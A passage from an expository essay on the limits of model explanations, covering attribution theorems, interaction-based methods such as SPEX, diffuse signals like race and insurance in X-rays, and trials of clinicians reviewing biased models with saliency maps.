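A rule that is guaranteed to catch 90 per cent of changes can be guaranteed to clear no more than 10 per cent of flat responses. The two guaranteed rates can add up to at most 100 per cent, a total that a coin toss already reaches.

The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously around its current value and the background to include some values outside the range the user is asking about. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine either response with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

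A model whose only feature is income shows how the proof works. Suppose it gives an applicant a 0.5 chance of approval, and a slightly higher income would raise that chance. By completeness, income's attribution is 0.5 minus the model's average output over the background. If that average is 0.3, the attribution is +0.2. If the model gives much richer applicants higher chances, so that the average is 0.8, the attribution becomes −0.3, even though the model's output is unchanged for applicants with similar incomes to this one. Bilodeau and colleagues can produce any attribution alongside any local behaviour by adjusting the model far from the input.

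This example contains no interaction, and neither do the models in the proof, which are sums of one-feature functions. Attributions can therefore fail because one feature's effect is curved or because several features interact. A yes/no feature has only two values, so its effect can't be curved. With such features and a uniform background, the attributions for an additive model determine exactly how each flip changes the output, so they can mislead only when features interact.

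The theorem covers some common uses of attributions. One is *recourse*, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome. Another is checking whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. They may have been right, but as the XOR example shows, a value of zero does not establish this. For very small changes to a feature, the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the input itself) is reliable where SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not be.

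A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks behave this badly. Bilodeau and colleagues give one average-case result, for the one-feature models $ax^n-x$ with a random coefficient $a$. At $x=1$, with a suitable background centred on zero, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied single features by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the networks' outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in nearly every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

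The results for tables seem more informative than those for images. The image experiments concerned single pixels, which hardly anyone wants to change one at a time, and the researchers approximated SHAP in them by blocking out groups of pixels.

They propose stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model on altered inputs. For XOR, four runs cover every possible input. For ten pixels that might hold a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's dependence on those pixels more than 90 per cent of the time and never falsely report it. Dependence here means that the output moves by more than 1 per cent when the pixels change by up to 5 per cent, and the calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features tested, so 20 pixels would take more than 100 million runs.

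### Listing the interactions instead

An explanation could list interactions as well as single features. This would distinguish the two models in the table, since XOR would have an entry for the pair and the additive model would not. But a model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. A person reading one entry a second without a break would need nearly six days for the pairs and more than five years for the triples.

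A list can be much shorter if most interactions are negligible, and there is good evidence that they often are. Much of it comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The group masks some of the input's features with a neutral value and records the output $v(T)$ when only the features in $T$ remain visible. The interaction of a set $S$ is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

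It is called an AND interaction because it counts only when every feature in $S$ is visible. In the credit example, the formula gives one point for each feature and three for the pair. The model's output equals the sum of the interactions among the visible features plus the output when everything is masked.

That last fact holds for every model, because it only rewrites $2^n$ outputs as $2^n$ interactions. Ren and colleagues tested the more important claim, that nearly all of these interactions are close to zero, on three language models with up to seven billion parameters. They used 1,000 sentences and chose ten words from each, which gives 1,024 possible interactions per sentence. They counted an interaction as salient if it had more than 5 per cent of the strength of the strongest one. In 85 to 90 per cent of the sentences, the output rose on average as more words became visible, which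 is a condition of their theory. These sentences had 29 to 51 salient interactions on average, depending on the model, and the others had 43 to 80. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) reports about 20 to 80 across a wider range of networks and tasks.

These are small shares of 1,024, but 29 to 51 interactions is still three to five times the number of words being explained. Those words were also only part of the text, because finding every interaction among $n$ features takes $2^n$ runs of the model, or 32,768 for 15 words. Researchers leave the rest of the text visible to the model but don't explain it. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) makes clear that such results cover only the logic among the chosen words.

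Ren and colleagues also prove that interactions must be sparse if none exceed a certain size, the output rises on average as more features become visible, and the output doesn't collapse too quickly when features are masked. For an input with $n$ features, the number of salient interactions of each size then grows at most roughly as $n^p$, unless positive and negative ones nearly cancel. In their tests, $p$ was about 0.9 to 1.5. With $p=1.2$, $n^p$ is about 16 for ten words and about 4,000 for a thousand, so a sparse set of interactions can still be far too large to read.

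Sparsity fails in some cases, including the parity rule, under which every set of features has a non-zero AND interaction. But the number of interactions depends on the kind being counted, so a count is not very informative unless we know the kind. If the basic unit is "an odd number of these features are visible" instead of an AND, the parity rule takes a single term, while an AND of ten features takes 1,024.

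### How many interactions remain

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the odd-or-even vocabulary to reach much longer inputs. Their method approximates the model's output on a masked input, with the features in $S$ visible, by

$$\sum_{T\in L}w_T\,(-1)^{|T\cap S|}$$

where $L$ is a short list of interactions and $w_T$ is the weight of the interaction among the features in $T$. Each term adds its weight when an even number of its features are visible and subtracts it when the number is odd. SPEX chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, of the kind that recovers messages from noisy channels, so that it can pick out the large terms without trying them all. A review of 1,000 to 2,000 words takes about 43,000 runs of the model.

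Kang and colleagues measured the short list's accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output across random masks that the list reproduces. They used film reviews, questions about a paragraph (DROP) and questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). The last column shows the better result from LIME and the Banzhaf value, two methods that score features one at a time.

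| Task and input length | Interactions kept | $R^2$ of SPEX | Best $R^2$ without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SHAP did far worse on this measure, often worse than always guessing the average. However, SHAP values are meant to add up to the output on the full input, not to predict outputs on masked inputs.

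The table supports the claim that a few interactions can account for much of a model's output, but 82 interactions still leave 29 per cent of the variation in long reviews unexplained, and the shortest list, for DROP, leaves 45 per cent. The lists get shorter as the reviews get longer, but accuracy also falls, so longer reviews are probably not simpler, and SPEX may just miss more of their interactions. The masks also hide about half the words at random, and an $R^2$ measured on such fragments may not hold for the reviews that people write.

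*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs about tenfold. It uses the observation that when many features interact, smaller groups of them usually interact too. For example, if three words interact strongly, so do most of the pairs among them. Decision trees suit this pattern, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. On film reviews and on matching images with captions, about 200 interactions were enough to match the accuracy of the full list. A later method, in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), calculates scores from the trees without shortening the list. ProxySPEX approaches its results only by keeping more interactions, which takes much more computation.

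Sparsity also depends on the model. Under the majority rule with 10,001 votes, the individual votes together account for about 64 per cent of the variation in the decision, but they all count equally, so the best list of 200 terms reaches an $R^2$ of only about 0.013.

Lists of 36 to 370 interactions are too complex for a person to work with unaided. A person could read 82 entries, but would also have to combine them. To work out what happens if one word is removed, they would have to find every interaction that contains the word, reverse the sign of each and add up the changes. Butler and colleagues use an optimization program for this, which searches the list for the words whose removal changes the output most. They acknowledge that interactions are harder for people to parse than single-feature scores. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) count SPEX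 among the methods that have difficulty meeting some of their five tiers of evidence for trustworthiness. Yu helped to develop both SPEX and ProxySPEX.

The few strongest interactions can still be very informative. Single-feature methods score "never" and "fails" separately in "Her acting never fails to impress", while SPEX identifies the pair. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the word "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. An overseer checking whether the model had answered on a wrong basis could act on that one interaction without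 reading the others.

But such an entry may not hold for the next prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made trivial changes to the wording around multiple-choice questions, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In their case studies, 60 to 80 per cent of the salient interactions either changed sign or at least doubled or halved in strength, even when the model's answer stayed the same. The top 3 to 5 per cent of interactions reproduced the outputs closely, but even 3 per cent is about 490 interactions for one of their questions, which has 13 words including the options and 16,384 possible AND and OR interactions.

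Part of this instability may come from the measure itself. The formula for $I(S)$ adds and subtracts $2^{|S|}$ outputs, so small fluctuations in them can accumulate. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) warns that slight noise can significantly change the extracted interactions, especially the large ones. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable.

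## Signals spread across whole medical images

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays can score well by finding drains instead, but it will then miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The drain is a shortcut, like the patient ID numbers in the medical dataset that Ribeiro and colleagues describe. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists the drain among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging, along with a case where the scanner's identity predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly. *RoentMod* describes the marker that shows which side of an X-ray is the patient's left. Hospitals differ in how their images look and in how many of their patients have a disease, so a model can learn to recognize the hospital by its marker instead of recognizing the disease.

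An overseer who suspects that a model relies on a drain or a marker can cover it and rerun the model. This does not work for a *diffuse signal*, which spreads over the whole image, because covering any one part barely weakens it. A list of the patches that mattered would have to include nearly all of them, as with the sepia photographs on which LIME fails.

### Recognizing race from X-rays

The best-known diffuse signal reveals a patient's race. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and the networks predicted it accurately on almost every kind of image.

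| Images | AUC, same collection | AUC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

The team then tested whether familiar factors could explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and breast density plus age with 0.61. The diagnoses attached to the chest X-rays reached 0.61 at most. A model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, while the image networks were above 0.95. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, so the researchers also cut off the brightest pixels, where bone appears. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

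A recorded variable can be a poor predictor even if the image shows the same thing in more detail. Body-mass index, for example, is one number, while an X-ray shows the shape of the chest. Comparing only patients in the same body-mass group is therefore a more convincing test, and when Gichoya and colleagues did this, the networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99. One control did produce a large drop: a network trained on data with equal disease distributions across the groups reached only 0.75. Balancing data usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

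Next they tried to locate the signal in the image. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, where slow waves give the broad shapes and fast waves give edges and texture. Networks trained on the slow waves alone did well until the images were obviously blurred, and those trained on the fast waves alone did well even on images that the team's radiologists could no longer identify as X-rays. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also reports tests on narrow bands. A band of fairly slow waves gave an AUC of 0.86 for White patients, and a band of much faster waves, with no waves in common with the first, gave 0.84.

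For the patch experiments they divided each chest X-ray into a three-by-three grid. They blanked one patch and trained a new network on what remained, and did this for each of the nine patches. The AUCs were all 0.90 or 0.91. They also trained networks on a single patch, enlarged to full size:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
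| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A network can recognize race fairly well from one ninth of an image, but it does clearly better with the whole image. With whole images, one type of network reached an AUC of 0.94, meaning it ranked 6 of every 100 pairs of patients wrongly. The same type of network ranked 12 wrongly with the best single patch and 40 with the worst. Gichoya and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe performance on one ninth of the image as almost identical, in most cases, to performance on the whole.

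The researchers also used saliency maps, which highlight the regions that most influenced a network's output. The highlighted regions did not consistently match any part of the body. When the researchers covered the highlighted region with a rectangle, the AUC fell from about 0.94 to between 0.79 and 0.88 in the earlier version of the study, and the published article reports values of 0.67 or more. These drops are larger than those from blanking a patch, probably because the researchers did not retrain the network for this test. A network that has only seen whole images may do worse when it meets a black rectangle, and without retraining it cannot learn to use the evidence elsewhere. The test therefore shows how much one particular network depended on the covered region. Retraining is needed to find out whether race can still be recovered from the rest of the image.

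### Predicting insurance from normal X-rays

It is harder to see how an X-ray could reveal a patient's type of health insurance than their race, which has some known physical correlates. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained three networks to tell privately insured patients from publicly insured ones. Insurance type is a strong indicator of income in the United States. They used 36,255 images from MIMIC, a collection from one Boston hospital, and 6,261 from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. All the patients were under 65, because older Americans get public insurance automatically, and none of the images showed disease or medical devices.

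| Network | MIMIC | CheXpert | MIMIC, White patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| MedMamba | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SwinV2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUCs fell to about 0.5, the level expected by chance. The signal is real but much weaker than the one for race. DenseNet121, the best of the three models, ranked 30 of every 100 pairs incorrectly.

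Insurance varies with race, and networks can recognize race, so the networks might have been using race to predict insurance. In the MIMIC training set, 43.5 per cent of images of White patients came from people with private insurance, compared with 27.1 per cent of images of Black patients. But the best of five models that predicted insurance from age, sex and race reached only 0.59, and training the networks on White patients alone made almost no difference on MIMIC. The five models used three age bands and three racial groups, so exact ages might have improved their predictions somewhat. Even so, demographics seem to explain only a minority of the result.

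Chen and colleagues ran the patch experiments with MedMamba, whose AUC on whole images was 0.668. Removing one patch lowered the AUC to between 0.651 and 0.667, and keeping only one patch lowered it to between 0.592 and 0.638. The best single patch, at the top left, retained about four-fifths of the whole image's advantage over guessing, and even the worst, at the bottom right, retained more than half. The test set had 3,628 images, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.01, so the small differences between the AUCs after removing different patches are weak evidence of which patch matters most.

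The researchers suspect that the signal comes largely from patients' bodies, through the long-term effects of nutrition, stress and access to care. Their main reason is that the networks did best on MIMIC, where all images came from one hospital, so differences between hospitals could not have helped. But a single hospital takes X-rays in different departments, with different machines and with patients standing or lying down. The study included both of the usual frontal views, and patients' insurance may be related to where in the hospital they were X-rayed.

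### Redundant signals and joint signals

A signal can be diffuse in different ways. It is *redundant* if many parts of the image each contain much the same information, and *joint* if no part is informative alone but the combination is. In the XOR model, for example, neither input alone helps to predict the output. An X-ray would contain a joint signal if the textures of the two lungs matched in one group of patients and differed in another, with every texture equally common on each side in both groups. Comparing the lungs would then separate the groups perfectly, although looking at either lung alone would not help.

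There is also an arrangement between these two, in which each part adds a little independent evidence, as the pixels did in the flagged scan. A network's results on single patches can show how much the evidence from different patches overlaps. If the scores from the nine patches were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, then combining them would give an AUC of

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{9} z_i^2}\right),\qquad z_i=\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_i)$$

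where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For a network with an AUC of 0.94 on whole images, the possible arrangements predict the following results:

| How nine patches carry the signal | One patch kept | One patch removed |
|---|---|---|
| The same information in each | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Equal and independent shares | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Only in the combination of all nine | 0.50 | 0.50 |
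| Observed for race | 0.60–0.88 | 0.90–0.91 |

Removing a patch rules out the purely joint arrangement but hardly distinguishes between the other two. Keeping a single patch is much more informative. The AUCs after removal are a little lower than expected under either of those two arrangements. But removing the nearly uninformative bottom-middle patch lowered the AUC as much as removing most of the others did, so some of the drop probably comes from differences in how the networks were trained.

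The single-patch results for race show much redundancy. If the nine patches supplied independent evidence, the formula would give a combined AUC above 0.99, with about one pair in 300 ranked wrongly. The actual network ranked 6 in 100 wrongly, and a different type of network ranked 2 in 100 wrongly on the same collection (an AUC of 0.98). The insurance signal looks redundant too. Even if eight of the nine patches were as weak as the weakest one, independent evidence would give a combined AUC of about 0.77, but MedMamba reached only 0.67 on whole images. The calculation assumes that a network combines evidence well, which may not be true of one trained on fewer than 30,000 images.

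Redundancy makes a signal hard to remove but not hard to explain. If a network gives the same answer about race when everything except one top patch is removed, that patch is close to a sufficient reason for the answer. But other patches may serve equally well, so two auditors could again receive different and equally accurate reasons. By contrast, damaging any part of a joint signal destroys it, but explaining the signal requires listing every part.

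Patch experiments cannot show how a network uses the pixels within a patch. A ninth of a 224-by-224 image has about 5,600 pixels, and a network might recognize race from their average, from a few edges or from an intricate pattern involving all of them. Even if all nine patches contain the same signal, that signal could be simple or very complicated.

### Beer, beans and knees

Several causes can also be redundant with one another. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the study used more than 25,000 X-rays, and that the researchers believe knees contain no hidden truth about beans or beer but that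 the predictions are not mere chance.

Their explanation is that the networks picked up traces of where and how the X-rays were taken. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had already found that a network could identify the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with more than 95 per cent accuracy, and that patients differed between centres. If people near one centre eat more beans, a network that recognizes the centre's equipment can predict whether a patient eats beans without detecting anything about the knee.

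Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the researchers tried to remove these traces, with only marginal success. When a network could no longer use one pattern, it learned another that it had previously ignored. Hill mentions that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. A model that no longer depends on the equipment may therefore still depend on the site or the date rather than the knee.

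Beans were a good choice of label because everyone knows in advance that a knee cannot show whether someone eats them. If the label had been the risk of needing a new knee, an AUC of 0.73 might have been mistaken for a medical discovery. Saliency maps would not have helped much, because *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes that the bean predictions came with saliency maps too, and calls them spurious.

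### Looking for a shorter description

A signal can be spread over every pixel and still have a short description, such as average brightness in the flagged scan. To show that the race signal has no short description, researchers would have to rule out every candidate, and so far they have tried only a few.

Gichoya and colleagues tested whether average pixel values for different tissues could predict race and got an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. But the distribution of brightness does contain some of the signal. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each of 298,827 chest X-rays to 255 numbers, the percentages of pixels at each level of grey. This discards every shape in the image, since shuffling the pixels would leave the numbers unchanged. Their best model could still tell Black patients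 from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

To find out how much of the signal the grey-level counts capture, Burns and colleagues compared them with full images from the same patients, all taken on a single model of X-ray machine. The counts scored 0.65 to 0.67 and the full images 0.99, so the counts got about a third of the way from guessing to the full-image result. On images taken at one fixed tube voltage, the counts scored about 0.74 to 0.75, which is half of the way. The researchers point out that body build still affects the counts, so these scores may partly reflect body build.

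A list of 255 percentages is too much for a person to take in, but Burns and colleagues could describe some of it in words. On average, images of Black patients had more pixels in a dark range that corresponds to background, skin, muscle and some of the lungs, and fewer in a bright range that corresponds to bone and some organs. A person can understand those two differences, but the AUCs above come from all 255 percentages.

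Shrinking the images gives another set of shorter descriptions. Banerjee and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays at 12 resolutions, including these:

| Resolution | Numbers per image | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.63 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.72 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 0.84 |
| 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 0.92 |
| 160 × 160 | 25,600 | 0.96 |
| 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 0.98 |

This is much like the first section's curve of size against accuracy, drawn for a vocabulary of coarse pixels. It rises slowly, and at 16 numbers, already too many to reason with, most of the signal is missing. But the curve shows only that coarse pixels are a poor vocabulary for race. If the signal were a difference in fine texture, for instance, one well-chosen measure of texture might do better than thousands of coarse pixels.

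Another possibility is that networks recognize how an X-ray was taken. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affect what networks predict about race. One such setting is the view, which is whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back, as is usual at the bedside, or from back to front. Lotter also found that using a separate decision threshold for each view reduced underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely calling a patient healthy, so that the patient gets no treatment.

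However, the view can only be a small part of the race signal. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) tabulates an X-ray collection in which 31.1 per cent of the images of Black patients and 24.1 per cent of those of White patients were back-to-front. Guessing "Black" for back-to-front images, from the view alone, would achieve an AUC of about 0.535, far below 0.98. Other settings may add to this, and a network may respond to combinations of them.

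It also does not fully explain the differences in diagnosis. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant race difference in AUC for any of them. But when all patients had the same threshold, the false-positive rate (the share of patients without a condition whom a model flags anyway) differed by race. The difference was still significant in 102 of the models when comparing patients at the same hospital with the same view, and in 88 when the comparison also accounted for age. Separate thresholds for each view may therefore help, but they would probably leave much of the gap.

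Some of the remaining signal may be anatomical. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* used AI-generated changes to images to find what a network responded to. One attribute it found was a lower position of the collarbones relative to the tops of the lungs in Black patients. A radiologist can look for this, unlike a grey-level count.

Photographs of the retina are the best example of people learning to see what a network had found. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) note in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that a 2018 network told men's retinas from women's with an AUC of 0.97, but that nobody had yet replicated the result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* later reported an AUC of 0.93 with a network trained on 84,743 photographs, when clinicians knew of no distinct differences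 between the sexes' retinas. On a separate set of 252 photographs, the network was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 per cent of those with disease in the fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision. Part of the signal therefore seems to be in the fovea, although diseased eyes may also differ from healthy ones in other ways.

Delavari and colleagues (2023) later taught people to tell sex from retinal photographs. This shows that at least part of the signal can be described simply enough for people to use, even though specialists had looked at such photographs for their whole careers without noticing it. But people may not be able to learn all of it. Someone who goes from guessing to being right somewhat more often has learned a useful cue, while the network may combine that cue with many others.

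The partial explanations of the race signal overlap, so they cannot be added up. Grey-level counts, for example, depend on both body build and machine settings. Familiar descriptions recover part of the signal, but no one has yet put the rest into words. This supports the claim that a full explanation of the signal is long in the vocabularies tried so far. It is weak evidence that the explanation is long in every vocabulary, especially since the retinal signal looked just as mysterious until people studied it closely.

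### Whether a diagnosis uses the signal

These networks all learned to predict race, insurance or diet because researchers trained them to. The fact that race can be predicted from an X-ray does not show that a hospital's model for detecting pneumonia uses race.

Banerjee and colleagues replaced the last layer of a network trained to detect disease, then trained only the new layer to predict race. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the racial group. The new layer is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. Its success shows that the activations contained information about race. However, the network was first trained on everyday photographs, and general-purpose image features may carry some of that information whatever the network is later trained to diagnose.

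A model can also contain information that it never uses. Suppose a network computes two numbers for each X-ray, one tracking pneumonia and one tracking race, and its diagnosis depends only on the first. A probe would easily find race in the second number, but changing that number would not change any diagnosis. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* separates the question of what a model encodes about patients from the question of what it uses.

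Gichoya and colleagues suggest that models use race, because other studies had found that diagnostic models perform differently across racial groups. They acknowledge that their own study did not establish any new disparities. The differences in performance are consistent with models using race, but a model that doesn't use race could also perform worse for one group because of differences in image quality or label accuracy.

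Later work from MIT, described by Trafton in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, provides better evidence. The models that were best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance between groups, as one would expect if they were using demographics as a shortcut. This is still a correlation across models, and a model unusually sensitive to machine settings might both predict demographics well and have large performance gaps. A more direct test is to change the signal in an image, for instance with synthetic edits, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Researchers can also weaken the signal before training, as *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) does by preprocessing the X-rays, but the signal is so redundant that they then have to check that the model has not found it elsewhere.

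## Whether explanations help people notice a wrong basis

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model usually cannot retrain it or test it on altered X-rays. They see a diagnosis, perhaps with a short explanation such as a coloured map of the image or a paragraph of text. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This safeguard works only if clinicians notice when an explanation reveals a bad reason for the diagnosis. Researchers have tested versions of this safeguard on several hundred clinicians.

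### What a saliency map leaves out

The usual explanation for a medical image is a saliency map. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, made theirs with a popular method called Grad-CAM. Their network reduces an X-ray to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 1,024 activations in each cell, and computes a score $s$ for each diagnosis from these. Grad-CAM finds how steeply the score rises with each of the 1,024 kinds of activation, averaged over the grid. It then multiplies each cell's activations by these slopes and adds up the results:

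$$M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{1024}\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

$A^k_{ij}$ is activation $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, and $M_{ij}$ is the brightness of that cell on the map. Software then enlarges the 49 values to cover the X-ray.

The sum over $k$ turns 1,024 numbers per cell into one, so the map shows which regions of the image contributed to the network's output but not which properties of those regions mattered. Methods that hide parts of the image and rerun the model have the same limitation, because hiding a region removes all its properties at once.

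Doctors check for glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and comparing its width with that of the cup, the hollow at its centre. A large cup relative to the disc is a warning sign, but a large disc alone is not. Suppose one eye has a 1.5 mm disc with a 0.6 mm cup, and another has a 2 mm disc with a 0.8 mm cup. The ratio is 0.4 in both, so a network that uses the ratio gives both eyes the same score, while one that uses disc size gives the second eye a higher score. A saliency map could highlight the disc for either network, so it might not show which feature the network is using.

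In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong reasons of this kind using 1,345 eye photographs. They made five versions of the photographs, each showing different parts, and trained and tested separate networks on each version.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its edge | 0.78 |
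| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

Based on these figures, the networks seem to use the right part of the image. They perform well when the disc is visible and close to chance when it is not. SHAP maps also highlighted the disc, along with the edges of the photograph, where the three cameras used for the collection leave different marks.

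Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the cut-out in the glaucoma images only, so that it showed some of the surrounding retina. The AUC of the networks trained on cut-out discs rose to 1.0 at every enlargement, even the smallest. The discs had not changed, so these networks were apparently treating a larger visible area as a sign of glaucoma. Networks trained on whole photographs had no cut-out size to learn from, and they may rely on size much less. The SHAP map could not show whether a network was relying on size, since it would highlight the disc either way. Clinicians may make a similar mistake, too often judging small discs healthy and large ones glaucomatous.

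### Clinicians shown an obviously biased model

A heatmap that highlights the wrong region should be easier to catch. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomized trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no AI help on the first two cases, AI predictions on the next six, and advice from an imaginary colleague on the last. Of the clinicians, 226 saw heatmaps with the AI predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone.

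Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

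Clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent without AI. With the biased models, it fell to about 62 per cent without heatmaps and 64 per cent with them, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the bad explanations to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. The trial was a web survey of clinicians who were younger than average, and people with more training in reading heatmaps might have done better. Still, this was a favourable case for explanations, because the model's wrong basis was a visible part of the image where pneumonia could not be. When a network uses a diffuse signal, like those that reveal race or insurance type, its heatmap may not show a doctor anything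 so clearly out of place.

### Signals the user does not suspect

Jabbour's participants could see the bias on the map in front of them, but an engineer checking a model before release may have no image that contains the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this by deliberately training networks to use shortcuts. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur) to all the training images of one class, for example the hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried it in training. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it happened less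 than 10 per cent of the time for every signal.

They then compared saliency maps using a visual similarity score, where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. On hand X-rays with the tag, three of the four mapping methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, and the fourth scored 0.81. The maps can therefore reveal a visible shortcut if the image contains it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

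On images without the tag, the maps have no tag to highlight. For three of the methods, the faulty network's maps were still only weakly similar to the sound network's (0.35 to 0.39), but an engineer has only one network and cannot make that comparison. An explanation can therefore contain information about a shortcut that a person looking at it does not recognize. This may partly reconcile the paper with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

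Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

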